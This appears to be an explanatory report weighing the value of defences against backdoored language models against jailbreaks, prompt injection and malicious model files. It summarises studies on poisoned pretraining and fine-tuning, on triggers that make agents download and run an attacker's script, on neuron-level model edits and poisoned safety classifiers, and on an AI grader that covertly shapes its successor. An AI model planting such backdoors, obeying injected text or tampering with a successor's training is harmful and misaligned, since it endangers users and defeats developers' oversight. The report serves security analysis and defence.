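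The developer also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's examination of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that an attacker with little skill could reuse one fixed jailbreak across many requests. That jailbreak will keep working for as long as anyone keeps the model. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the harmful requests for their own tests.

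Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. F5, a security company, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap averaged four months in 2026. For any task an open-weight model can do, an attacker needs neither a jailbreak nor a backdoor. This supports the sceptics' conclusion about unlocking backdoors, and would still support it if every company with a hosted model solved jailbreaks.

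Fine-tuning services give attackers a similar opportunity with hosted models. Some companies let customers train a private version of a model on their own examples without seeing its parameters. In 2025, customers could use such services to make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with almost any harmful request. The company can screen the examples, test the finished model or withdraw the service, which it can't do once it has released the parameters. Even an attacker who only wants to remove the refusals can therefore benefit from a backdoor, because hiding the change behind a trigger may let the model pass the company's tests. This gives a company that sells fine-tuning some reason to look for backdoors that turn off refusals, even if its standard model is easy to jailbreak.

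### Keeping a jailbreak working, and using it unnoticed

A jailbreak of a hosted model works until the developer fixes the weakness it exploits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a weakness once they know about it, but often don't find out. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

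A patch may also stop only one version of an attack. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published jailbreaks they used, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of the popular ones. The ideas behind them still worked after the rewrite. OpenAI re-tests new models against the jailbreaks it found in earlier ones, which should make old ideas less useful over time, at least on OpenAI's models.

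Hosted models can also change without warning. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with biology questions, in which the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models changed little between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless questions to 57%. Although that change made the model more permissive, another could disable a jailbreak that worked the day before.

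The part of jailbreaking that has become most difficult is probably keeping it secret. Someone who needs dozens of attempts sends the developer dozens of suspicious messages. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so each failure may make the next attempt harder. An attacker can partly get around this by finding a jailbreak with one account and using it with another. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer doesn't see the attempts at all.

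### Is a planted trigger more dependable?

Supporters of backdoor research can reply that an attacker with a trigger avoids these problems. The trigger should work every time, the attacker doesn't have to search for it, and the developer won't patch a weakness it doesn't know about. If so, a backdoor would be worth planting even if jailbreaks were fairly easy.

There is little evidence so far that backdoor triggers work every time. The strongest unlocking backdoors that Hughes and colleagues planted in six models had success rates of 22% to 82%. In its test, FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in some area, and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks were almost as effective as having no safeguards. These experiments used different models and requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. An attacker who cared only about success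 could probably plant a stronger trigger than Hughes and colleagues did, but these figures give no reason to think that triggers are inherently more reliable than jailbreaks.

Permanence is a better argument, because jailbreak patches don't remove a trigger. Retiring the model does, however, and OpenAI's flagship changed at least three times between early July and mid-November 2026, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the developer reuses the poisoned data, the next model may learn the same trigger, but the attacker can't know until that model is released. Ideas for jailbreaks often carry over to new models too, and sometimes to other companies' models.

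A trigger has a clear advantage in secrecy while the attacker is trying to get the model to comply. An attacker with a trigger needs only one message and leaves no record of failed attempts, whereas a jailbreaker may need dozens of messages. Most of that advantage disappears once the model complies, because instructions for making a weapon look the same to a classifier whether a trigger or a jailbreak produced them.

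Much of the recent progress against jailbreaks comes from classifiers, which an unlocking backdoor in the main model does not switch off. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, describes tests of an early version of the model with the biological classifiers turned off. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while every version with the full safeguards refused them all. (OpenAI later supplied a version that refused without the classifiers.) On that task, a trigger that removed the early model's refusals would have given an attacker almost no advantage, because the model rarely refused anyway and the classifiers would still have blocked the requests.

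To benefit from the trigger, the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers, by jailbreaking them or by tampering with them in advance. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that an insider could probably poison a safety classifier without testers noticing any loss of robustness. A developer that relies on classifiers to stop jailbreaks therefore has to protect both the classifiers and the main model from backdoors.

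### When the backdoor becomes the cheaper path

Suppose an insider at an AI company wants help with a cyberattack and estimates that planting a backdoor that also gets past the company's classifiers would cost $5,000 in time and risk. The figure is invented, and the true cost could be far higher for someone who fears prison. If the company's model costs $58 to jailbreak, the insider will do that instead, and a defence against backdoors prevents nothing. If a jailbreak costs $14,000, the backdoor is the better choice.

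If both methods work 90% of the time, a backdoor defence would then deter attackers who value the goal at between about $5,600 and $15,600. It would have deterred none of them while jailbreaks cost $58. Jailbreak defences should therefore raise the value of backdoor defences most for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have done most to make jailbreaks expensive and a successful attack could do the most harm.

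But the attacker may not need that company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that when one model refuses people, they will try others, so security depends heavily on the weakest models available to them. If Grok is good enough for the attacker, the alternative to a backdoor still costs $58, however well Anthropic and OpenAI defend their models. If an open-weight model is good enough, the alternative costs roughly as much as running that model.

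A backdoor in a hardened model is therefore worth the effort mainly to an attacker who cannot use another model instead. Some will want the copy that a particular company or government uses, or a password to a developer's internal models. Others will need abilities that only the leading models have. This last group's advantage is temporary, because a model with similar abilities, and refusals that can be removed, may be available within months.

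Those months could still give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common, a delay the UK AI Security Institute calls an "adaptation buffer". An attacker with a working backdoor in a leading model could use the ability at once, before those preparations were finished.

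## Who controls the model's inputs: the attacker, an honest user or a third party

Someone has to type a jailbreak into the model, so a $58 jailbreak can replace a $5,000 backdoor only if the attacker will be the user. Often the user will be someone else, such as an office worker who wants a summary or a programmer whose agent is setting up a server.

The value of a backdoor defence depends on who writes the text the model reads. An attacker who is also the user can choose between a trigger and a jailbreak. If an honest user writes the prompts, the attacker needs a trigger that will appear in that person's ordinary work. An attacker who can place text where the model will read it can use prompt injection instead.

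### When the attacker types the prompt

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who builds a model with an unlocking backdoor, offers it through an API and waits for other people to build applications on it. The attacker then sends one of those applications a harmful request containing the trigger. The model stops refusing only when the trigger is present, so a safety audit that doesn't use the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

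One detector can catch both the trigger and the jailbreak here because they are so alike. Many universal jailbreaks are fixed strings or templates that an attacker adds to any harmful request, and a password trigger works the same way. Yi and colleagues' detector attaches the user's message to a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. If the model stops refusing, the message probably contains a trigger. On average, the detector ranked messages with a trigger above messages without one more than 99.6% of the time. The figure was over 96% for popular jailbreaks, which the detector was not built to find.

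An attacker who built the model could keep a private copy without refusals, so a backdoor trigger is useful to them only if the application offers something the copy lacks, such as access to a company's files. For an attacker who did not build the model, a jailbreak is the obvious alternative, so the argument that backdoor defences add little while jailbreaks remain easy is strongest in this case.

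### Triggers that turn up in honest work

An attacker who targets the user has to predict what the user will type, or what the model will read while doing the user's work. The trigger can be a topic, a date, an organisation's name, a folder on the user's computer or a routine request. In Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, an altered open model answers ordinary questions correctly, but when someone asks it to "summarize today's meetings", it tries to read a settings file instead. The file in the demonstration held a harmless test value, but such files often hold passwords on real computers.

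The trigger an attacker chooses determines who the victims are. An organisation's name singles out one target, while a topic affects anyone who asks about it. If the application tells the model the date, a date trigger can activate every copy on the same day, even if the attacker lost access to the model long before.

The drawback is that a trigger that occurs in honest work can also occur in a test. Suppose one conversation in a million contains it. A developer who tries 10,000 varied prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trigger, while a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would activate the backdoor about 100 times daily. If one conversation in a thousand contained the trigger, the same test would include it about ten times, and the developer would probably notice even slightly conspicuous behaviour. A secret string avoids this problem because nobody types it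 by accident, but the attacker has to get it into the model's input.

### Secret words and topics compared

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of trigger. The attacker in the paper is a model builder who fine-tunes an open-weight model to slant its answers, then shares it on a site such as Hugging Face for others to download and deploy. More than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, tested attempts to make answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI more hostile or more favourable.

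With a word trigger, the model was supposed to slant its answer only if a question on the topic also contained a chosen word, such as "honestly", "truck" or "btw". With a topic trigger, it was supposed to slant its answer to any question on the topic. A second AI model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the unaltered Llama 2 scored 0.13.

Backdoors with word triggers raised the average score to between 0.17 and 0.22, depending on the method, and those with topic triggers raised it to between 0.21 and 0.48. The 0.48 came from one method, which fine-tunes the model on hostile answers written by GPT-4. The simplest topic method, which used only text from Llama 2, averaged 0.21, about the same as the word triggers. Das and colleagues suspect that the GPT-4 method did well because its training examples were better, so the advantage of topic triggers over word triggers is less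 certain than the averages suggest.

The best method was still effective. In the version that placed the hostile text after a normal answer, poisoning 5% of the fine-tuning data was enough to score 0.52 or 0.53 on all three topics, and the model did as well as before on a test of general knowledge. One other method scored higher on Joe Biden, at 0.61, but it cut the model's accuracy on the same test from 46% to 21%, so few people would deploy the resulting model.

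Making Llama 2 more favourable to a subject was harder than making it hostile, and hardly worked with either kind of trigger. The best score was 0.10, against 0.13 for the unaltered model. Llama 2 was already positive about all three subjects. Das and colleagues also found that it was less likely to produce the favourable training answers than the hostile ones, which probably made the favourable ones harder to learn.

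The paper also tests two ways of removing the slant. Further fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors left the GPT-4 method's average almost unchanged. Comparing the model's output with a clean model's and replacing suspicious words worked much better, but this requires a trustworthy second model and roughly doubles the computation.

A negativity score of 0.5 does not show that the answer would change anybody's mind. A topic trigger is also hard to keep secret, since anyone can ask several models about Joe Biden and compare the answers. A word trigger hides the slant better but affects only people who happen to use the word.

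An attacker may not need a trigger in the finished model. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the attack worked at most 0.2% of the time. The models then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no poisoning in the data or the scoring. The tool always gave correct answers, so consulting it earned the models higher rewards. The attack success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training and to between 13% and 30% on new ones.

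The tool's replies during training could also give a model preferences, for example for particular brands, that persisted after deployment even when the model did not call the tool. Such a preference is a planted bias rather than a backdoor, because it needs no trigger, but it reaches honest users in the same way. Zhang's result also gives less reason to expect that later training will remove whatever an attacker planted earlier.

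### A file path that runs the attacker's code

A backdoored agent can do an honest user much more harm than giving a slanted answer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's program on its user's computer. The researchers, from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Anthropic and elsewhere, assumed an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data.

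They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used the design of the open-weight Qwen3 models. About half a million poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these documents in the style of commit messages, forum answers, manuals and other technical writing. In the main version, each document states as a fact that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. One looks like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentions in passing that a folder with "anthropic" in its path now requires an extra installation step.

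The extra step is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it immediately. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so they can change what the backdoor does without changing the model.

Hu and colleagues then trained each model to be a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. This training used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on instructions and terminal tasks, training on preferences for safe answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. It did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the share of triggered prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 samples averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the fine-tuning that taught the model to act as an agent, and 92.7% at the end.

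One of the two triggers tested was a file path containing "anthropic", which appeared naturally in the user's own request. The other was a string of ten rare characters inside accompanying text, such as a chat message or a log file, as if an outsider had put it there.

| Model size (parameters) | Path: command at least once in 32 samples | Path: share of all samples | Rare string: command at least once in 32 samples | Rare string: share of all samples |
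|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues had the model answer each of 995 requests 32 times, and the 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one answer contained the command. If the chance were the same for every answer, a rate of just under 8% per answer would be enough to produce that figure. The actual rate per answer was much higher, at 50.9% on average and between 37.2% and 61.8% in three separate training runs. But if every request had triggered the command half the time, practically all of them would have done so at least once in 32 tries. So some requests must trigger it nearly every time, and others rarely or never.

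The figure that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one particular request to work has about an even chance. Someone who wants to get into a company whose staff make hundreds of such requests will probably succeed eventually, which is why Hu and colleagues chose the 32-sample measure. Both figures count commands the model wrote, and a real agent may need permission to run them, so neither figure is the share of computers an attacker would take over. In a sample of the commands triggered by the path, a second model classified 98.5% as ones that would have downloaded and run the script.

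The path trigger also worked on folders that never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than a list of specific folders. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on general tests.

Part of the gap between the two triggers, 50.9% and 1.8%, may come from differences in the tasks. The path requests were setup tasks. One asks the agent to prepare a group of servers "using the remote setup script", which naturally involves downloading and running a script. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The checks for false alarms used general terminal tasks and the rare-string tasks with the string removed, so they don't show how the model would react to a setup request that mentioned some other company's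 folder. If it ran the command there too, the backdoor would be much easier to discover.

Half a million documents is also far more than the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, in a single training run, the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 samples for 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in commercial models, because the attack grew stronger with model size in every comparison. That extrapolates a long way from 4 billion parameters, and the experiment left out a stage of training on high-quality data that commercial developers often add.

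Even so, the sceptical argument has little force against this attack, because its success does not depend on how easy jailbreaks are.

### Text planted where an agent will read it

An attacker who wants to run code on a stranger's computer can instead use prompt injection, which NIST, the US standards agency, also calls agent hijacking. The attacker needs no access to the model's training and can start immediately.

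Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. Participants hijacked agents on every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Developers' figures for newer models are similar or lower. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that attacks succeeded on average 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the three versions of GPT-5.6 when the instructions were hidden in material an agent processed. When an automated attacker put the instructions directly into the chat with the Sol version, about 0.05% succeeded. For coding work, the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's published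 test results, with a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, in tests that let the attacker adapt and make 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same class, had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark run by Gray Swan.

The attack success rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, collected by VentureBeat, attacks on coding tasks never succeeded. When the agent used a graphical interface, viewing a screen and clicking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78%. Attacks evidently fail in some situations after almost any number of tries, just as some requests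 never trigger Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

Comparing companies is harder. By mid-2026, Anthropic was publishing prompt injection results for four kinds of agent work and OpenAI for one, according to VentureBeat, while Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

A low score can also mean that the testers did not think of the right attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode where an automatic check replaces the user's approval of each command. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then broke the same mode in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

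Rehberger's attack began when a user asked an agent to summarize a web page. The site refused the agent's normal request, so the agent tried again with a command-line tool and received a compressed archive. It unpacked the archive, declined to run the program inside and wrote a small script to read the contents. But it ran the script in the attacker's folder, where one file had the same name as a standard system component, and the script loaded that file instead of the real one. No text told the agent to do anything harmful, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would have found nothing.

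Determined attackers often fail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed an open challenge in which about 6,000 injection attempts all failed. He took this as a sign that training models to resist injection is working, but he would still not use an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### How far injection can replace a backdoor

Prompt injection is often the better choice for an attacker who doesn't need a specific victim. Many agents read the public web. The attacker loses little if an attempt fails, and can change the instructions at any time. With a backdoor, the attacker must choose the trigger and planted behaviour before deployment, although a script like the one in Hu and colleagues' attack allows some flexibility.

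Success against one target depends on how often its agents read the attacker's text. At a success rate of 3% per reading, one email has a 3% chance of working, and 50 readings have a 78% chance if each is independent. At 0.4%, 50 readings have only an 18% chance. Results for repeated attempts suggest that these 50-reading estimates are too high. Each attempt also leaves text that a filter might block or an investigator might find. A path trigger that works half the time needs only a few ordinary requests, and the user supplies the text. The attacker still has to get the backdoor into the model the target uses, which could easily be the hardest part.

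On present evidence, combining a secret string with an injection seems harder than plain injection and no more effective. The attacker has to poison the model and also place the string where the agent will read it. Hu and colleagues' rare string worked in 1.8% of samples, while plain injection worked about 3% to 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. The two tests used very different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. A planted string might still be useful against a model that is very good at ignoring hidden instructions, because the string doesn't contain an instruction.

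Injection cannot replace a backdoor if the attacker cannot get text in front of the agent. A company might let its agents read only its own code and documents, and an outsider would then have to break in before injecting anything. The attacker would not have to deliver a trigger like Hu and colleagues', because the company's name is already in its file paths. (Their command would fail on a computer with no internet connection, since it has to download a script.) Injection is also little use for slanting the answers that millions of people get about a politician, unless the model looks the subject up on pages the attacker can edit. Better defences against injection would leave more attackers with a backdoor as their only option.

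## Who can plant a backdoor, and what else they could do instead

An attacker whose only option is a backdoor still needs a way to plant one. Anyone can publish text that a developer may collect for training. Fewer people can supply a dataset or model that others build on, and fewer still work for a developer. An AI system that helps train its successor may also be able to tamper with it. More access generally makes a backdoor easier to plant, but it also gives the attacker other ways to do the same harm, which limits the value of defending against backdoors.

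### Publishing text on the web

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI models from tampering, describes poisoning public text as "spray and pray". The attacker can't control whether the text survives the developer's filters, whether the developer trains on it, or whether it has the intended effect.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with little text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' smallest successful attack came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. The team pretrained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of clean data and number of poisoned documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. If Souly and colleagues are right that the number of documents needed stays the same as the dataset grows,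 larger datasets make the attack easier, because they give the attacker more places to put them.

But most attackers do not want the gibberish those models produced. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether such a backdoor survives realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether poisoning survives later training when the share of poison is larger. They pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and harmless answers, and on human preferences between answers. Of the four attacks they tried, the only one that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, which a jailbreak can also do.

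| Attacker's goal | Trigger needed? | Result after safety training | Could a jailbreak replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce gibberish | Yes | Worked on up to 100% of prompts, and still worked with 0.001% of the data poisoned | No, if the victim is another user |
| Make the model reveal private text in its prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack did, except in the smallest model | Partly, since handwritten attacks also leak some text |
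| Make the model favour a product or a false claim | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice | No |
| Make the model comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers | Yes |

The unlocking backdoor had already failed before safety training. The models had not learned to answer harmful requests coherently, and when the trigger appeared, they often broke down into repetitive nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unlocking a model through pretraining data alone may be difficult in practice. They leave open whether it would work with more poisoned data or a more capable model, since their models had seen only about 5% of the data in a full training run.

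This supports the sceptical argument about outsiders who want a model without refusals, even if jailbreaks become difficult, because their backdoor may not work at all. Defending against poisoned web text could still prevent considerable harm, because the attacks that worked were mostly ones a jailbreak can't replace. A jailbreak also can't replace the later attack in which Hu and colleagues made agents run a stranger's program. The value of the defence depends on how much harm those attacks would do.

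There is at least one reported exception. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get past the model's refusals. One case without a controlled comparison is weak evidence of how often this would work. R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone who wanted to remove its refusals could have done so directly.

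### From a web page to a training set

These experiments put the poison straight into the training data, but a real outsider has to get it there. One possible route is Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues calculated that someone who edited articles just before the site's regular archiving could have supplied up to 0.27% of one large training set. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller part of some newer datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) looks at comment sections instead, because Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the dataset it uses as an example.

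They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted comments into saved copies rather than posting them. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training set is therefore

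0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and think automated commenting software could post that many. But the calculation counts pages that have no comment section. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted them.

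However, an attacker may need far more than 250 comments to match 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents in their main experiment. By the same calculation, getting that many poisoned pages into a training set would take nearly 13 million accepted comments.

Later processing can weaken the poison further. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims that one brand was better than another. Graf and colleagues also pretrained models on data in which such claims made up 0.1% of the tokens. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then preferred the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model.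 Fine-tuning on clean instructions removed most of this effect, bringing the figures to 54.0% and 51.3%. The larger models in this experiment kept less of the bias.

That is hard to reconcile with two other findings. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences that lasted through fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that grew stronger as they trained the model to be an agent. The three teams planted different behaviours and used different training recipes, and nobody has yet worked out which differences matter, so a developer can't safely assume that its own fine-tuning will remove the poison.

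Someone who posts anonymous comments probably risks little more than a moderator deleting the comments. The developer has the advantage of inspecting its data after the attacker has acted, but it has to know what to look for. It could also close this route by stripping comments from web pages before training, as Graf and colleagues suggest.

For most outsiders, using a jailbreak, an open-weight model or a prompt injection is quicker than poisoning the web to plant a backdoor. Poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker who wants to influence many users at once and can accept failure, such as a government that already runs propaganda campaigns.

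### Supplying a model or a dataset

Many organisations download a model from a public site such as Hugging Face instead of training their own. The model is often a compressed or fine-tuned version uploaded by someone other than the original developer. The uploader controls every parameter, so an attacker who uploads a model avoids the uncertainty of poisoning web data.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker can make a model file harmful by altering fewer than ten of the model's neurons, the small units that each compute one number. They chose neurons that do almost nothing in ordinary use and rewrote them to produce a fixed command when a trigger appears. As in Hu and colleagues' attack, the command can be short because it only has to fetch and run a longer program.

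An altered version of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open-weight model built for command-line work, produced the command in 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger and in none of those that didn't. This required only seven neurons and 23 examples. The same method worked less well on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with a success rate of 51.0% using 23 examples and 83.7% using 2,393.

Hu and colleagues needed half a million poisoned documents to reach 50.9% with their better trigger. The models and tests differ, but someone who can edit the file has little reason to poison pretraining data. Each agent program expects commands in its own format, though, and Zeng and colleagues found that an altered model produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time in a format it had not been fitted to. A supplier who doesn't know which program the victim uses will often fail.

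A supplier can also offer poisoned training data instead of a finished model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The technical work of planting a backdoor has become very cheap. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave this work to AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which had no internet access and were not allowed to train anything. The agents edited small vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Each completed backdoor cost about $10 to $29 in fees. For the image filters, the work took one to two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters blocked one attempt.

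Some of the altered models were filters that decide whether an image is safe to publish. In 93% to 100% of cases, a faint pattern invisible to people made them accept images they would otherwise have rejected. Others read documents, and in 78% to 100% of cases the pattern made them return text the attacker had chosen.

The $29 cost of a backdoor covers only an altered copy of a small model on the attacker's own computer, and excludes the hardware. The attacker still has to persuade somebody to use that copy, for example by giving it a name that resembles a popular model's. By contrast, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $58, and that jailbreak works on a service that is already running. Finding victims therefore probably accounts for most of a backdoor supplier's cost.

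### How a supplier might be caught, or avoid the model altogether

Altered files can be detected. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that doesn't need a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the altered models they tested, but also 9.7% of the clean ones. If one upload in a thousand were altered, a site using it would get about 97 false alarms for every altered model in its collection. Dabholkar and colleagues' auditing agent flagged all the altered models and none of the clean ones, but they tested it on only a handful of models.

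Comparing the uploaded model with the one it is supposedly based on may be more practical. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes many parameters slightly, while their attack changes a few by a lot. A supplier who is caught may lose little, though, if they can open another account and upload the model again.

Ordinary malicious software is a strong alternative to backdooring a model. In October 2026, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) reported that someone had tampered with a release of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace for Cursor, a code editor. The release tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. Such an extension runs with the user's permissions, so the attacker didn't need to change the model. Cursor removed the release.

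An organisation that lets its programmers install any extension gains little from checking its models for backdoors, because a supplier can get the same access more easily through an extension. These checks are more useful to an organisation that already controls its software. Its security tools can scan an extension for a malicious script, but in a model file the same command is spread over thousands of numbers and appears as text only when the trigger is present.

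Getting past an image filter without a backdoor is even easier. Before Dabholkar and colleagues altered the filters, they scored only about 0.5 to 0.8 out of 1 on the test collections, so a person who wants to publish one harmful image can probably find one that gets through. A backdoor is worth the effort for someone who needs almost every image to get through.

### Working inside a developer

Most of the data that developers use for fine-tuning is private, so an outsider usually can't poison it. Banerjee and Aarne think insiders have a better chance, because they can study the filters and write examples that pass them. They also suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the web.

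*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, similarly points out that an insider doesn't have to break in. It cites a news report about an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of AI models by manipulating code. A defence against poisoned data would not stop an attacker who changes the code instead.

An insider's job determines how many alternatives to a backdoor they have. An annotator like the one in the SUDO experiment can submit false labels and do little else. An engineer with access to the deployed system may be able to replace the model, change its standing instructions, or edit the program that passes its commands to a computer. An engineer who only wants a model without refusals might be able to use an internal version that never had them, or copy the parameters and remove the refusals at home.

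An engineer who can write to the model file could also use Zeng and colleagues' method, which needs no poisoned data and very little computing. Their altered version of Qwen3.6-27B scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work, so a drop in performance would not have revealed the change. Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to a model's parameters as a lesser threat because they are easy to detect, but they are considering crude changes, such as setting parameters to zero or adding random noise, which make the model visibly worse.

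A developer can use a checksum to detect both a replaced model and a few altered neurons, without knowing anything about the trigger. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The developer records the checksum of the model it has tested and later compares it with that of the model in use. The check is useless if the backdoor was already in the model when the developer recorded the checksum, or if the attacker can change the record.

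Insiders need fewer resources to plant a backdoor than outsiders do, but they risk more. Their employer knows who they are and may have logs of what they did, and they could face criminal charges. Banerjee and Aarne consider an attack by an insider moderately likely and one by a government the most likely. The two can overlap, since a government may recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals who want money will mostly steal models or hold companies' files to ransom instead, because those crimes pay better.

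Executives are also a concern, because they can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence an internal investigation. Their seniority also makes other methods easier, including ordering a change to the model. For an executive, the advantage of a backdoor or a secret loyalty is that colleagues and customers don't find out about it.

### An AI system that helps to train its successor

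Developers increasingly use existing models to write training examples, grade answers and edit code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists ways a rogue employee or AI model could use such work to manipulate later models. Either could poison the examples, training tasks or tests, or corrupt the training code or grading models.

In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues simulated two of these attacks on Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model. The training was officially meant to shorten the model's answers, but its hidden purpose was to make the model fond of either the United Kingdom or turkeys.

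In one version, the researchers told a model to love the target, had it write 10,000 short answers, and removed every answer that openly referred to the target. In the other, a grader scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning and gave extra credit for praising the target. Both methods produced the hidden preference, which grew stronger as the poisoned share of the data increased.

Draganov and colleagues then tried to detect the poison before training with an AI reviewer, a search for unusually common words and a search for unusual topics. These checks worked better on the poisoned grading than on the poisoned answers, and the results varied with the target. The planted preference was a bias with no trigger, so the experiment did not test a backdoor. The researchers designed the grader to misbehave, so the experiment shows that a grader could do this, but not that any model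 would do so without being designed to.

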